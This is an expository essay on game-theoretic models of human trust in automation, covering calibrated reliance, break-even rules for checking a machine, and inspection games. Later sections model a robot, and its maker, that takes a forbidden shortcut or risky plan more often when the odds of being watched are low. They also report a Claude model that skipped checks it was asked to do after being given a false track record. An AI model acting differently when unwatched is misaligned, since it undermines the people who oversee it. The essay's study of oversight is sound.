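# Relying on a Machine or Checking It: Game-Theoretic Models of Human Trust in Automation

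## What it means to rely on a machine and to check it

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide when to let a machine act on its own and when to check what it has done. The machine may be an autopilot, a robot, a navigation system or an AI assistant. Psychologists and engineers have studied this question for more than thirty years, often with simulators and questionnaires. Over the same period, game theorists built models of trust between people, in which trusting is a choice that can lead to gains or losses. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, say the two fields developed in relative isolation. Models that draw on both can help determine how much people should check a machine and whether they check it too much or too little.

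A hospital supervisor sends a robot across the building with a tray of medicines. She can check the robot by following it on a screen, ready to stop it, or rely on it by doing her paperwork while it makes the delivery unchecked. If she checks, her paperwork goes undone. Her trust is her expectation that the robot will serve her well on the trips she does not watch, and its trustworthiness is how well it actually behaves on those trips. The robot can fall short because it lacks competence, for example if it cannot find the right ward. It can also fall short because of its manufacturer's aims, for example if the manufacturer wanted to advertise fast delivery times and programmed it to cut through a corridor it should keep out of.

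If she expects 95 good deliveries in 100 and gets about 95, her trust is well calibrated. Trust can also be too high or too low, and *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, gives cases of each. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course, for 24 hours by the review's account, until the ship ran aground. Both are cases of over-reliance, which means accepting what the machine does when it is wrong. In a case of under-reliance, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

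### A few ideas from game theory

Game theory becomes useful when someone besides the supervisor also has a choice to make. Usually that is the robot's maker, who decides how the robot behaves and may gain from behaviour the supervisor would not want. If the robot failed at a fixed rate whether or not anyone was watching, the supervisor would only have to weigh the effort of watching against the losses it prevents.

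The players are those who make choices, here the supervisor and the maker. Payoffs are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player, and they can reflect time, money, or regret. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the robot always takes the safe corridor, the supervisor's best response is to do her paperwork. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which everyone is playing a best response, as when all drivers keep to the left and nobody gains by switching alone.

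Sometimes no pair of fixed plans has that property. Suppose the maker gains from the shortcut only when nobody sees it. If the supervisor always watches, the maker will choose the safe corridor, and she would do better not to watch. If she never watches, the maker will choose the shortcut, and she would do better to watch. The remaining option is a mixed strategy, a plan that picks among actions with set probabilities, such as watching 40% of deliveries at random.

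In a repeated game, the same players meet over several rounds, and each can respond to what the other did before. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If both give, each gains 2 points, and if neither gives, both get 0. If only one gives, she loses 1 and the other gains 3. In a single round, a player does better by not giving, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, she may do better by playing tit-for-tat, which means giving first and then copying the other player's last move. Modellers usually assume a fixed chance of another round after each one. If that chance is 98%, the game lasts 50 rounds on average.

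Tit-for-tat requires the player to know what the other side did, and most models assume she can find this out without effort. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, argue that finding out takes effort even for small things, such as whether a card payment went through for the right amount or whether a coffee machine has started to make worse coffee. They expect it to take more effort with software whose workings the user cannot see, and which its designers may have built to hide things from her. Their model therefore subtracts a cost from the player's payoff each time she checks.

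### Three meanings of trust

Formal work on trust uses the word in different senses. In organisational psychology and in much of the research on automation, trust is a mental state. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, because one expects that party to do something that matters, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They name three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area, and does not carry over to other areas. Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting person good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A person can have one or two of these qualities without the rest. For example, a kindly mentor who does not know the company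 may wreck a protégé's career, and an able and honest mentor may have no particular attachment to her.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a system but not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or because setting it up is more trouble than the job is worth. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, call trust a belief instead, since game theory can represent a belief as the probability that the other player will act in a given way. The supervisor's expectation about unwatched behaviour, described above, is close to this kind of belief.

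Economists have more often treated trust as an act. They usually study it with the trust game, associated with a 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe. An investor chooses what share of a sum of money to send to a trustee, the amount sent is multiplied by some factor above one, and the trustee decides how much to give back (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling trust from cooperation*). The share sent is the measure of the investor's trust. In a simple version from Wagner and Robinette's *Towards Robots that Trust*, an investor with 10 either keeps it or sends it all. If she sends it, the 10 becomes 30, and the trustee either splits the money evenly, leaving her with 15, or returns nothing. A trustee who cared only about money would return nothing, and an investor who foresaw this would keep her 10. In practice, investors send money and trustees return some of it far more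 often than this reasoning predicts.

Perret and colleagues argue that this confuses trust with one of its effects, since people cooperate for many reasons. Mayer and colleagues had made a similar point about workplaces. An employee may appear to trust a colleague she distrusts, working smoothly with him because a powerful manager would punish any foul play and she therefore takes no risk.

Their own alternative treats trust as a reduction in checking. Both they and Han and colleagues take the idea from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way to reduce the complexity a person has to deal with. In the formal version, a player checks her partner every round until the partner has built up a good enough record, and then checks only occasionally. An observer can measure this by counting how often she checks, without knowing anything about her state of mind, so the measure works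 equally well when the player doing the checking is software.

Suppose the supervisor leases the robot, sends it out with every tray, and watches every trip to the end. Han and colleagues would count her adoption and continued use of the machine as cooperation, so she trusts it on the economists' reading, but not at all by the measure of reduced checking. She may doubt the robot, or she may think it excellent and watch because the hospital's insurer insists. If two colleagues are then ill for a week and she stops watching, her checking has collapsed although her opinion of the robot has not changed. This is a weakness in using the number of checks to measure trust, because the number falls when trust rises but also when checking becomes more burdensome. It is good evidence about trust only if the burden of checking and the stakes have stayed the same.

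Razin and Feigh report that later definitions of trust in robots often drop the clause about monitoring in Mayer's definition. Some theorists hold that trust in the strict sense excludes control, while trust in a broader sense includes reliance on laws, contracts and the firms behind a product, and may grow stronger because those controls exist. A supervisor who knows that a regulator inspects hospital robots may watch them less as a result. Whether she then trusts the robot or the regulator is partly a question of definition, but it matters for predicting her behavior, because her checking should change if the inspections stop.

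### When a situation calls for trust

Wagner and Robinette approached the matter from the situation instead of the person. They wanted a robot to be able to recognise when somebody was trusting it, perhaps too much, and for that they needed conditions a program could test. They arrived at five:

1. The trustee does not act before the person who trusts.
2. If she takes the trusting action, what she gets depends substantially on what the trustee then does.
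3. If she declines, what she gets hardly depends on the trustee.
4. She does best if she trusts and the trustee comes through, worst if she trusts and is let down, and somewhere in between if she declines.
5. She believes it sufficiently likely that the trustee will come through.

The simple investment game meets these conditions. Sending the money yields 15 or 0, depending on what the trustee does, and keeping it yields 10 either way, which falls between the two. The hospital supervisor's case also meets them, as long as relying on the robot means leaving it alone. If she follows the whole trip with a finger on the stop button, the robot's behavior can no longer hurt her much, so the delivery no longer requires trust under these conditions.

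Wagner and Robinette tested whether ordinary people's judgements of trust matched these conditions. They had 128 online workers each read twelve short stories about two characters, Alice and Bob. Each story gave the possible outcomes and ended with a decision, and readers agreed or disagreed that the decision showed trust. In pilot runs, words such as "invest" and "hire" had made people see trust whatever the stakes were, so the final stories referred only to performing "an action". Across 1,536 answers, the correlation between the conditions and the readers' judgements was 0.592, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Behavioural researchers commonly call a correlation of 0.30 or above strong.

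Readers' answers matched the conditions more often when the conditions predicted trust (92.8%) than when they predicted none (66.4%). In one kind of story where they predicted none, agreement fell to 35.9%. In those stories, the character's own choice made no difference, and the outcome depended entirely on the other person performing well. The conditions don't count this as trust because the character has no safe option to turn down. Most readers still called it trust, and one explained that she was simply relying on Bob to perform well. The everyday word "trust" therefore also covers plain dependence, so some users who are asked whether they "trust" a system they have no choice about using are likely to say yes because they depend on it.

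In a second experiment, 120 people had to find their way out of a simulated office building in an emergency, with or without a robot guide. In some mazes walls hid the exit, and in others it was in plain view, so the robot wasn't needed. Wagner and Robinette counted their conditions as met when a person faced the difficult maze and chose the robot. Of the 50 people in that position, 74.0% said afterwards that they had trusted it, compared with 32.9% of the other 70, a correlation of 0.406. This is weaker support than it looks, because choosing the robot is itself one of the conditions, and people who have just followed a robot are likely to say they trusted it whatever the maze was like. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with whether the robot had guided them well (0.067). Nine people reported trusting a robot that had moved away from a visible exit and then stopped. Wagner and Robinette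 suspect that some participants gave the answer they thought was polite.

### What robot research can take from game theory

Razin and Feigh argue that game theorists, unlike robot researchers, have a definition of a trust situation that depends only on payoffs. Two requirements are widely accepted: betrayal must leave the trusting side worse off than not trusting would (exposure), and fulfilled trust must leave it better off (improvement). Game theorists often add a third, that the trustee must stand to gain by betrayal (temptation). Razin and Feigh would drop this one. A car maker gains nothing when its self-driving system crashes, yet the passenger was plainly trusting the car. In seven of the 34 realistic scenarios Razin and Feigh wrote for an experiment, the story required that the trustee do better by honouring trust than by betraying it.

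Their example is a driver who can let the car drive or take the wheel. The payoffs include feelings as well as costs:

| | The car would drive well | The car would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The driver lets it drive | 50 | −100 |
| The driver takes the wheel | −50 | 30 |

The driver's −50 represents an accident at the wheel that the car would have avoided, and the regret that follows. The driver's 30 represents the satisfaction of having been right to refuse. The maker gets 30 if the car does well when trusted and −50 if it fails. A driver who reasons from the maker's interests will conclude that the car is meant to work, compare the 50 for trusting a working car with the −50 for refusing one, and let it drive.

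This leaves out competence, because a maker may want the car to work and still sell one that does not. Razin and Feigh note that experimental games exclude questions of capability. The table can include competence if the driver assigns a probability p to the car driving well. Letting it drive is then worth 50p − 100(1 − p) on average, and taking the wheel is worth −50p + 30(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 130/230, so with these payoffs she should let the car drive only if she thinks it is more than about 57% likely to drive well.

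They also borrow a method from interdependence theory, an offshoot of game theory in social psychology, that splits a payoff table according to who controls what. With payoffs scaled by the largest one, the driver's own choice, averaged over what the car does, is worth −0.15 to her, which slightly favours driving herself. The car's performance, averaged over her choices, is worth 0.35. The match between the two, relying when the car works and refusing when it does not, is worth 1.15. Most of what is at stake for her therefore depends on calibrating her reliance to the car's performance, and a general inclination to trust or distrust cars would gain her very little.

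Razin and Feigh then tested whether such quantities predict what people do. They took 106 games that met their two requirements from a data set in which 116 students had played 240 games for money. The assumption that both sides are rational and selfish already accounted for 75.3% of the variation in how often people trusted, but models using the control measures did better with fewer terms. In a second study, 60 people chose whether to trust in scenarios that ranged from a friend's shortcut to a dating app and a military drone. There the selfish prediction accounted for only 55.6%, while several of the models using control measures classified over 85% of choices correctly. One reached 100%, but these scores call for caution because they measure fit to the data, and errors rose considerably when the models were used to predict choices outside it. Choices about machines were about as easy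 to fit as choices about people, which gives some support for applying the models to machines, though the sample was small and the payoffs were invented.

### Whether calculated reliance is trust at all

Some philosophers and economists would say that nothing described so far is trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. We rely on all sorts of regularities and are disappointed when they fail, but only someone whose good will we were counting on can betray us. The economist Oliver Williamson, in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), considered a firm that deals with a supplier because it has worked out that the supplier would not profit from cheating. He thought the firm was managing a risk, and that calling this trust only caused confusion.

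Mayer and colleagues give the more everyday example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. He is perfectly predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. They also limit their definition of trust to cases where the person trusting sees the other party as acting toward them with a will of its own. Read strictly, this excludes the delivery robot, though perhaps not the company that made it.

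Wagner and Robinette acknowledge that some researchers think human interactions cannot be reduced to numbers in a table, and claim only that such tables are "a useful place to begin". Wagner and colleagues add that they use games to describe situations without assuming that the players are selfish or rational, and the payoffs can represent regret and loyalty as well as money.

This seems to be enough for the supervisor's practical problem. Whether she should watch the next delivery depends on what she expects of the robot, the cost of watching and the cost of a bad delivery, and none of these changes if Williamson would not call her decision trust. His objection has more force against attempts to infer trust from behaviour, because an observer who sees her stop watching cannot tell whether she did so out of good will or because she calculated that watching was not worthwhile. Treating trust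 as reduced checking partly answers the objection even there. In Han and colleagues' model, a player who has seen a long enough good record stops deliberating about her partner each round, and Williamson thought real trust involved, in large part, no longer calculating. He could still reply that the point at which she stops was itself calculated.

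## When checking is worth its cost

The simplest model of the hospital supervisor's decision assumes that the robot makes errors at a fixed rate, whether or not it is watched.

Suppose she checks a delivery by phoning the ward once the robot has arrived. The call takes 3 minutes and uncovers 80% of wrong deliveries, since the nurse who answers sometimes glances at the tray without reading the labels. A wrong delivery takes 10 minutes to correct if the call uncovers it, and takes up 100 minutes of staff time if it doesn't. Let *a* be the robot's reliability, *c* the time a check takes, *d* the chance that a check finds an existing error, *k* the time it takes to correct an error the check finds, and *L* the time lost to an error that nobody finds.

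If she relies on the robot, a trip costs her (1 − a)L on average. If she checks, she pays c every time. When the delivery is wrong she then pays k with probability d and L with probability 1 − d, which brings the average to c + (1 − a)[dk + (1 − d)L]. Checking is cheaper than relying when

c < (1 − a) · d · (L − k)

The right-hand side is the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the time she saves by catching it. With her numbers, d(L − k) is 0.8 × 90 = 72, so checking is worthwhile if the robot's error rate is above 3/72, or a reliability below about 95.8%. At 95% reliability, she loses 5 minutes a trip on average if she relies on the robot and 4.4 if she checks it. At 97%, she loses 3 minutes if she relies on it and 3.84 if she checks. This close to the threshold, the wrong choice adds less than a minute a trip, so she doesn't need to know the robot's reliability exactly.

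The threshold moves as follows when one number changes and the others stay put:

| Change | Checking pays below a reliability of |
|---|---|
| None | 95.8% |
| The call takes 1 minute | 98.6% |
| The call takes 6 minutes | 91.7% |
| The call finds every error | 96.7% |
| The call finds 40% of errors | 91.7% |
| The call finds 20% of errors | 83.3% |
| An undetected error costs 1,000 minutes | 99.6% |
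| An undetected error costs 20 minutes | 62.5% |

Only the ratio of c to d matters, so halving the chance of finding an error has the same effect as doubling the length of the call. If an undetected error wastes 1,000 minutes, she should phone even if the robot gets 199 out of 200 deliveries right.

The rule assumes that a check never raises a false alarm. If the nurse wrongly reports a problem on 5% of good deliveries, and each false report also wastes 10 minutes, the threshold falls from 95.8% to about 95.2%.

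### Doing the job oneself

The supervisor could also carry the tray herself. Suppose this takes her 12 minutes and she gets one delivery in 100 wrong, with the same loss of 100, so she loses 13 minutes per trip on average. She should then carry the trays if the robot's reliability is below about 64%, send the robot and phone the ward if it is between 64% and 95.8%, and rely on the robot above that. Without a way to check, she should use the robot only above 87%, so being able to phone makes a fairly unreliable robot worth using.

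Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who can hand tasks to an AI, and find the same three options. Their "verification surplus" has the form of the rule above: the AI's error rate, times the chance of detection, times the value of a corrected error, minus the cost of checking. The worker may also get the task wrong when she redoes it, which lowers the value of finding an error. In their basic model, a worker does best to delegate everything or nothing, so a small improvement in her ability to spot errors can switch her abruptly from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it.

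They also separate the worker's losses from her employer's. If the supervisor herself loses only 20 of the 100 minutes wasted by a missed error, her own threshold is 62.5%. If the robot is 90% reliable and she knows it, she does best not to phone, although the hospital as a whole would gain if she did. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can leave the employer worse off, because workers who are bad at spotting errors start handing it tasks they used to do themselves.

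### Coleman's condition

In *Foundations of social theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman proposed a condition for placing trust in another person. The odds that he will behave well, p/(1 − p), must exceed the ratio of the potential loss if he doesn't to the potential gain if he does, with both measured against not trusting him.

The supervisor faces this problem when she has no telephone. Relying on the robot takes her 13 minutes less than carrying the tray if the delivery is good and 87 minutes more if it is bad. Relying on it therefore saves time on average only if the odds of a good delivery exceed 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1, which is the 87% reliability given above. The same condition gives the 57% threshold for the driver in the previous section, who could lose 130 or gain 100.

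If she phones the ward to check, a good delivery saves her 10 minutes instead of 13, but a bad one leaves her only 18 minutes worse off instead of 87. She then needs odds of only 1.8 to 1 that the delivery will be good, which is the 64% threshold for sending the robot at all.

Coleman's condition depends on the gains and losses people expect, and others can influence those expectations. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes network marketers who use stories to make the drawbacks of recruiting friends and family look like benefits. A supplier who plays down the loss from a wrong delivery could change the supervisor's threshold in the same way, without changing the robot.

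### How long to look

Someone checking an AI's draft can spend two minutes or twenty, whereas a phone call is either made or not. In *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how to measure the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) lets the worker choose how long to check. He assumes that if a draft contains an error she hasn't yet found, she has the same chance of finding it in each further minute of looking. Each extra minute therefore adds less to her overall chance of finding the error.

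In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it goes out undetected. Any checking saves time on average only if more than 5/(600 − 10) of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error. If the AI's error rate is higher, the person checking should spend long enough on each draft that only 0.85% go out with an error. This takes about 12 minutes a draft if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute if it is wrong 1% of the time.

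As long as checking is still worthwhile, a more accurate AI therefore saves her time but doesn't improve the finished work. The finished work improves if checking gets easier, if errors have worse consequences, or if the AI becomes so accurate that she can stop checking.

Lijo also calculates how much time a worker loses by misjudging the AI's error rate. If she thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does, she saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors come back. If she thinks it errs ten times more often than it does, she loses only about 7 minutes. With these numbers, it is safer to check too much than too little. The exact figures depend on his assumption about how people find errors, but over-trust never slowed the work or improved it under the other assumptions he tried.

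She also needs evidence before she can stop checking. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, she would need to audit 352 consecutive drafts without finding an error. By the same formula, the hospital supervisor would need 71 perfect deliveries in a row to conclude that her robot is above the 95.8% threshold. Her phone calls wouldn't be good enough to confirm this, since they miss a fifth of the errors.

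### When errors cluster

An average reliability can be accurate and still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries and gets 970 right, so the supervisor, applying the rule to the average, never phones. She loses 3,000 minutes to the 30 errors. But 5 of those errors came from 900 trips to wards in the old building, and 25 came from 100 trips to a new wing that the robot's map covers badly. If she phones only about the new wing, the calls take 300 minutes and the errors in both buildings take another 1,200, for a total of 1,500, half of what she lost by never phoning. Phoning about every trip would have taken 3,840 minutes, more than never phoning.

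This works only if she can recognise the risky cases beforehand. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo re-analyses, consultants received a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Those working alone got it right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it got it right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Lijo calculates that using the AI saved time overall only if dealing with a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. They may also have had little reason to care about errors in an experiment, and the published data don't show which explanation is right.

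A machine could help by flagging its doubtful cases. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with a language model and could verify its answers by following links or searching the internet. When the display showed the model's uncertainty about its output as a whole, they did less outside checking when the model was right than when it was wrong, as the rule prescribes. Other ways of displaying uncertainty also changed how much people checked, and one left some participants feeling that they didn't need to check.

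In hard cases, the machine often fails more, which makes checking more useful, but the person is also less likely to notice the errors, which makes it less useful. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. As tasks get harder, the AI's accuracy and the user's ability to detect its errors both fall, and verifying takes more effort. Suppose the same is true of the robot's new wing, where the nurses don't know the patients yet and a call finds only 10% of errors. The robot is wrong on a quarter of the trips there, but a call saves an average of only 0.25 × 0.1 × 90 = 2.25 minutes and takes 3. The supervisor should therefore skip the call and carry those trays herself.

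### Checks that cannot find the error

A check that misses an error takes as much effort as one that catches it, and it may leave the person more confident than before. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) followed novices debugging machine-learning code with a chatbot's help. One explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". More time to check would not have helped this person much, because they needed either more knowledge of the subject or a way to check that didn't depend on it.

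A check also has little value if it is likely to repeat the machine's mistake. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, yet over-reliance persisted. Some of them used the same chatbot to check its own answers.

People may not know how good their own checks are. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. They found no reliable link between how researchers had checked the code and how confident they were in their evaluation. Confidence was more closely linked to how much the researchers trusted the tool and themselves.

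Huang and colleagues show how one might estimate the chance of detecting an error from records. Their example is a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. Counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions, the AI was right in 36.8% of cases, the clinician in 44.7%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. Under their model, she spent most of her time with the AI on checking and caught about 9% of its errors. But the AI alone was right in 14 cases and the clinician with the AI in 15, so the estimate depends on a single case. They offer it as an illustration of the method, and it should not count as evidence about clinicians.

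### Do people weigh the cost?

Many experiments have found that people accept an AI's wrong answers even when the answers come with explanations, and some researchers blame cognitive biases. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from it. If so, explanations should reduce over-reliance only when they make checking much easier.

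They tested this on 731 online workers, who picked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot runs. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and gave no feedback after the training rounds, so that opinions of the AI would stay roughly constant.

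Without an explanation, people over-relied on the machine more in mazes of 25 × 25 squares than in 10 × 10 mazes. Highlighting routes as an explanation made no detectable difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance in 50 × 50 mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the 25 × 25 mazes, and suggest that these weren't hard enough.

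People over-relied on the AI more when it gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves, than when it highlighted the route. Over-reliance with directions in words was no lower than with no explanation. In an exploratory test, a group of only 15 people saw a highlighted route that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

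The researchers varied the benefit of being right by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved. People over-relied less when they were paid 50 cents. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

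In the rule's terms, larger mazes raised c, highlights lowered c and raised d, and the bonus raised L. Over-reliance moved in the expected direction in nearly every comparison, which is good evidence that it responds to costs and benefits but weaker evidence that people apply anything like the rule. The researchers never measured the cost of a check separately, so they could explain either result in the medium mazes. Money also can't be the only benefit of checking. The AI was wrong in a fifth to a quarter of the large mazes, so with a bonus of 50 cents a maze, perfect checking was worth 10 to 13 cents a maze, or a little over half a minute's pay. With a 1-cent bonus it was worth almost nothing, and the earlier studies paid no bonus. People who cared only about money would not have checked in those studies, and over-reliance would not have depended on the size of the maze. Some participants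 said they enjoyed the puzzles.

The first three studies also shared many participants, so they are not independent confirmations. The explanations were unrealistically good, since a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results may not extend to high stakes, experts or long-term use.

Later work supports parts of the account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, the closest equivalent in ordinary text to a route through a wall. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the rest. This difference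 fits the rule if users learn from bad answers, but it could also arise because people who check more find more errors.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who could earn money for accuracy asked for AI advice less often and, when it was available, answered more accurately than people who could not. But access to the advice lowered the share of correct answers in both groups.

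Lijo tested the threshold more closely, but on a Claude model rather than people. The model reviewed AI-written financial briefs, each containing nine figures. Lijo told it that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that missing an error wasted 600, so checking all nine saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong. When the model knew the true error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews at a rate of 2%, and checked everything at 10% or more. This mainly shows that it could do the arithmetic in its instructions. When Lijo told it that 3% of briefs were wrong but the true figure was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and missed errors in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Even after he warned it to treat claims about the track record as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and still checked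 nothing.

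## How often to check a machine that may behave differently when unwatched

The rule in the previous section takes the robot's error rate as given. This is reasonable for a robot that gets lost, but less so for one whose maker lets it take the forbidden shortcut, because whether the shortcut is worthwhile depends on how often the supervisor checks. Her checks then affect how many bad trips the robot makes, as well as how many she finds.

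Game theorists call this an inspection game. One side chooses whether to comply with a rule, and the other chooses whether to spend resources on checking, as with taxpayers and auditors or passengers and ticket inspectors.

Suppose that following a trip on the screen takes 5 minutes away from the supervisor's paperwork and always reveals any shortcut the robot takes. If she sees one, she spends another 10 minutes sending the robot round the right way. If she misses one, she spends an average of 60 minutes on complaints and incident forms. Compared with a trip through the safe corridor, the maker gains 1 point from a shortcut that nobody sees and loses 4 points from one that she catches.

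| | The robot takes the safe corridor | The robot takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| She watches | She loses 5 minutes; the maker gets 0 | She loses 15 minutes; the maker gets −4 |
| She does her paperwork | She loses nothing; the maker gets 0 | She loses 60 minutes; the maker gets 1 |

Let *g* be the maker's gain from an unseen shortcut, *F* its loss from one she catches, and *q* the share of trips she watches, picked at random. A shortcut is then worth (1 − q)g − qF to the maker on average. The safe corridor is the better choice for the maker if this is below zero, which means

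q > g/(g + F)

With these numbers, she has to watch more than 20% of trips. If watching reveals only a share *d* of shortcuts, this threshold rises to g/[d(g + F)]. If she noticed half the shortcuts on the trips she watched, she would have to watch more than 40% of trips. If she noticed fewer than one in five, the maker would gain from shortcuts even if she watched every trip.

### What sets each side's rate

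The formula gives the rate of checking that deters the maker, but it gives the person who checks no reason to keep to that rate. Once the robot always takes the safe corridor, she gains nothing by watching it.

When both sides choose without knowing the other's choice, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. A player will mix two actions only if they are equally good, since otherwise the player would always take the better one. If the robot takes the shortcut on a share *p* of trips, the person overseeing it loses an average of 5 + 10*p* minutes per trip if she watches and 60*p* if she doesn't. These are equal when *p* is 10%, which is also the error rate at which checking breaks even under the earlier rule. By the same reasoning, the robot's maker will mix only if she watches 20% of trips.

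Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. The supervisor's costs determine how often the robot takes the shortcut, and the maker's gains and losses determine how often she watches. Changing one number at a time gives some odd results:

| Change | She watches | The robot takes the shortcut | Her average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 6 minutes |
| The maker loses 9 points if she catches it | 10% | 10% | 6 minutes |
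| The maker gains 4 points if she doesn't | 50% | 10% | 6 minutes |
| Watching takes 2.5 minutes | 20% | 5% | 3 minutes |
| A missed shortcut costs her 110 minutes | 20% | 5% | 5.5 minutes |

In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty reduces how often she watches but leaves the number of shortcuts unchanged. The penalty at first makes shortcuts less attractive, but as they become rarer she has less reason to watch, and she watches less until the maker is again indifferent. She saves time but misses more shortcuts, and the two effects cancel out, so she is no better off. Making it easier to watch does reduce the number of shortcuts, because she is then willing to watch a robot that misbehaves less often.

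Her average loss of 6 minutes a trip is also more than the 5 minutes a trip she would spend watching every one. This is true whenever a shortcut causes her some loss even if she catches it. She could do much better by announcing in advance that she will watch slightly more than 20% of trips and then doing so. The maker would choose the safe corridor every time, and she would lose only about 1 minute a trip. The maker would be no worse off, since it gets 0 on average either way.

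### A robot with two plans

Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, applied this kind of reasoning to a robot that makes a plan and then carries it out. They have since developed several versions of the work, including the journal article *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2025).

In their example, a robot has to bring an employee coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. Under the safe plan, it delivers the coffee first and then goes back down a long corridor for the parcel. Under the risky plan, it puts both on one tray and saves a trip, but the coffee may spill on the parcel. There are two possible supervisors. The strict one considers the shared tray unsafe, and the lenient one doesn't mind it. The robot has information about both sets of rules but not about which supervisor it is working for.

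The supervisor has three choices. She can inspect the plan before the robot sets off, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. If she sees something she considers unsafe, she stops the robot. The payoffs with the strict supervisor are:

| | She inspects the plan | She watches the execution | She does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan: robot's payoff | −23.54 | −26.54 | −13.54 |
| Risky plan: supervisor's payoff | −1.835 | −9.5 | −20 |
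| Safe plan: robot's payoff | −17.80 | −17.80 | −17.80 |
| Safe plan: supervisor's payoff | −0.95 | −8 | 0 |

The robot's payoffs combine its losses from making a plan, carrying it out and not finishing the job. Standard planning software put the loss from execution at 14 for the safe plan and 10 for the risky one. Making the plans took 0.19 and 0.177 seconds, which Sengupta and colleagues scaled to 3.80 and 3.54. They set the penalty for not finishing at 20, twice the loss from executing the risky plan. If the strict supervisor rejects the risky plan before the robot sets out, the robot loses 3.54 + 20. If she stops it on the way, it loses another 3 for the part of the trip already made.

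The supervisor loses the most, 20, when she finds out afterwards that the robot broke a rule while she was responsible for it and not watching. Watching the robot is much more trouble for her than reading its plan, and stopping it halfway is more trouble than sending a plan back.

With a strict supervisor, any pair of fixed choices leaves one side wanting to switch. If the robot uses the safe plan, she does best not to look. The robot then does better with the risky plan, which gives it −13.54 instead of −17.80. Once it uses the risky plan, she does best to inspect plans, and once she inspects every plan, it does best to return to the safe one. This cycle does not arise with a lenient supervisor, because she has no reason to look and the robot can use the risky plan without upsetting her.

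### The trust boundary

The game with the strict supervisor has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, but Sengupta and colleagues reject it as a guide because the robot sometimes uses the risky plan, and they don't think a supervisor responsible for safety should accept this. They look instead for rates of checking at which the robot never gains from using the risky plan, and call the edge of this region the trust boundary.

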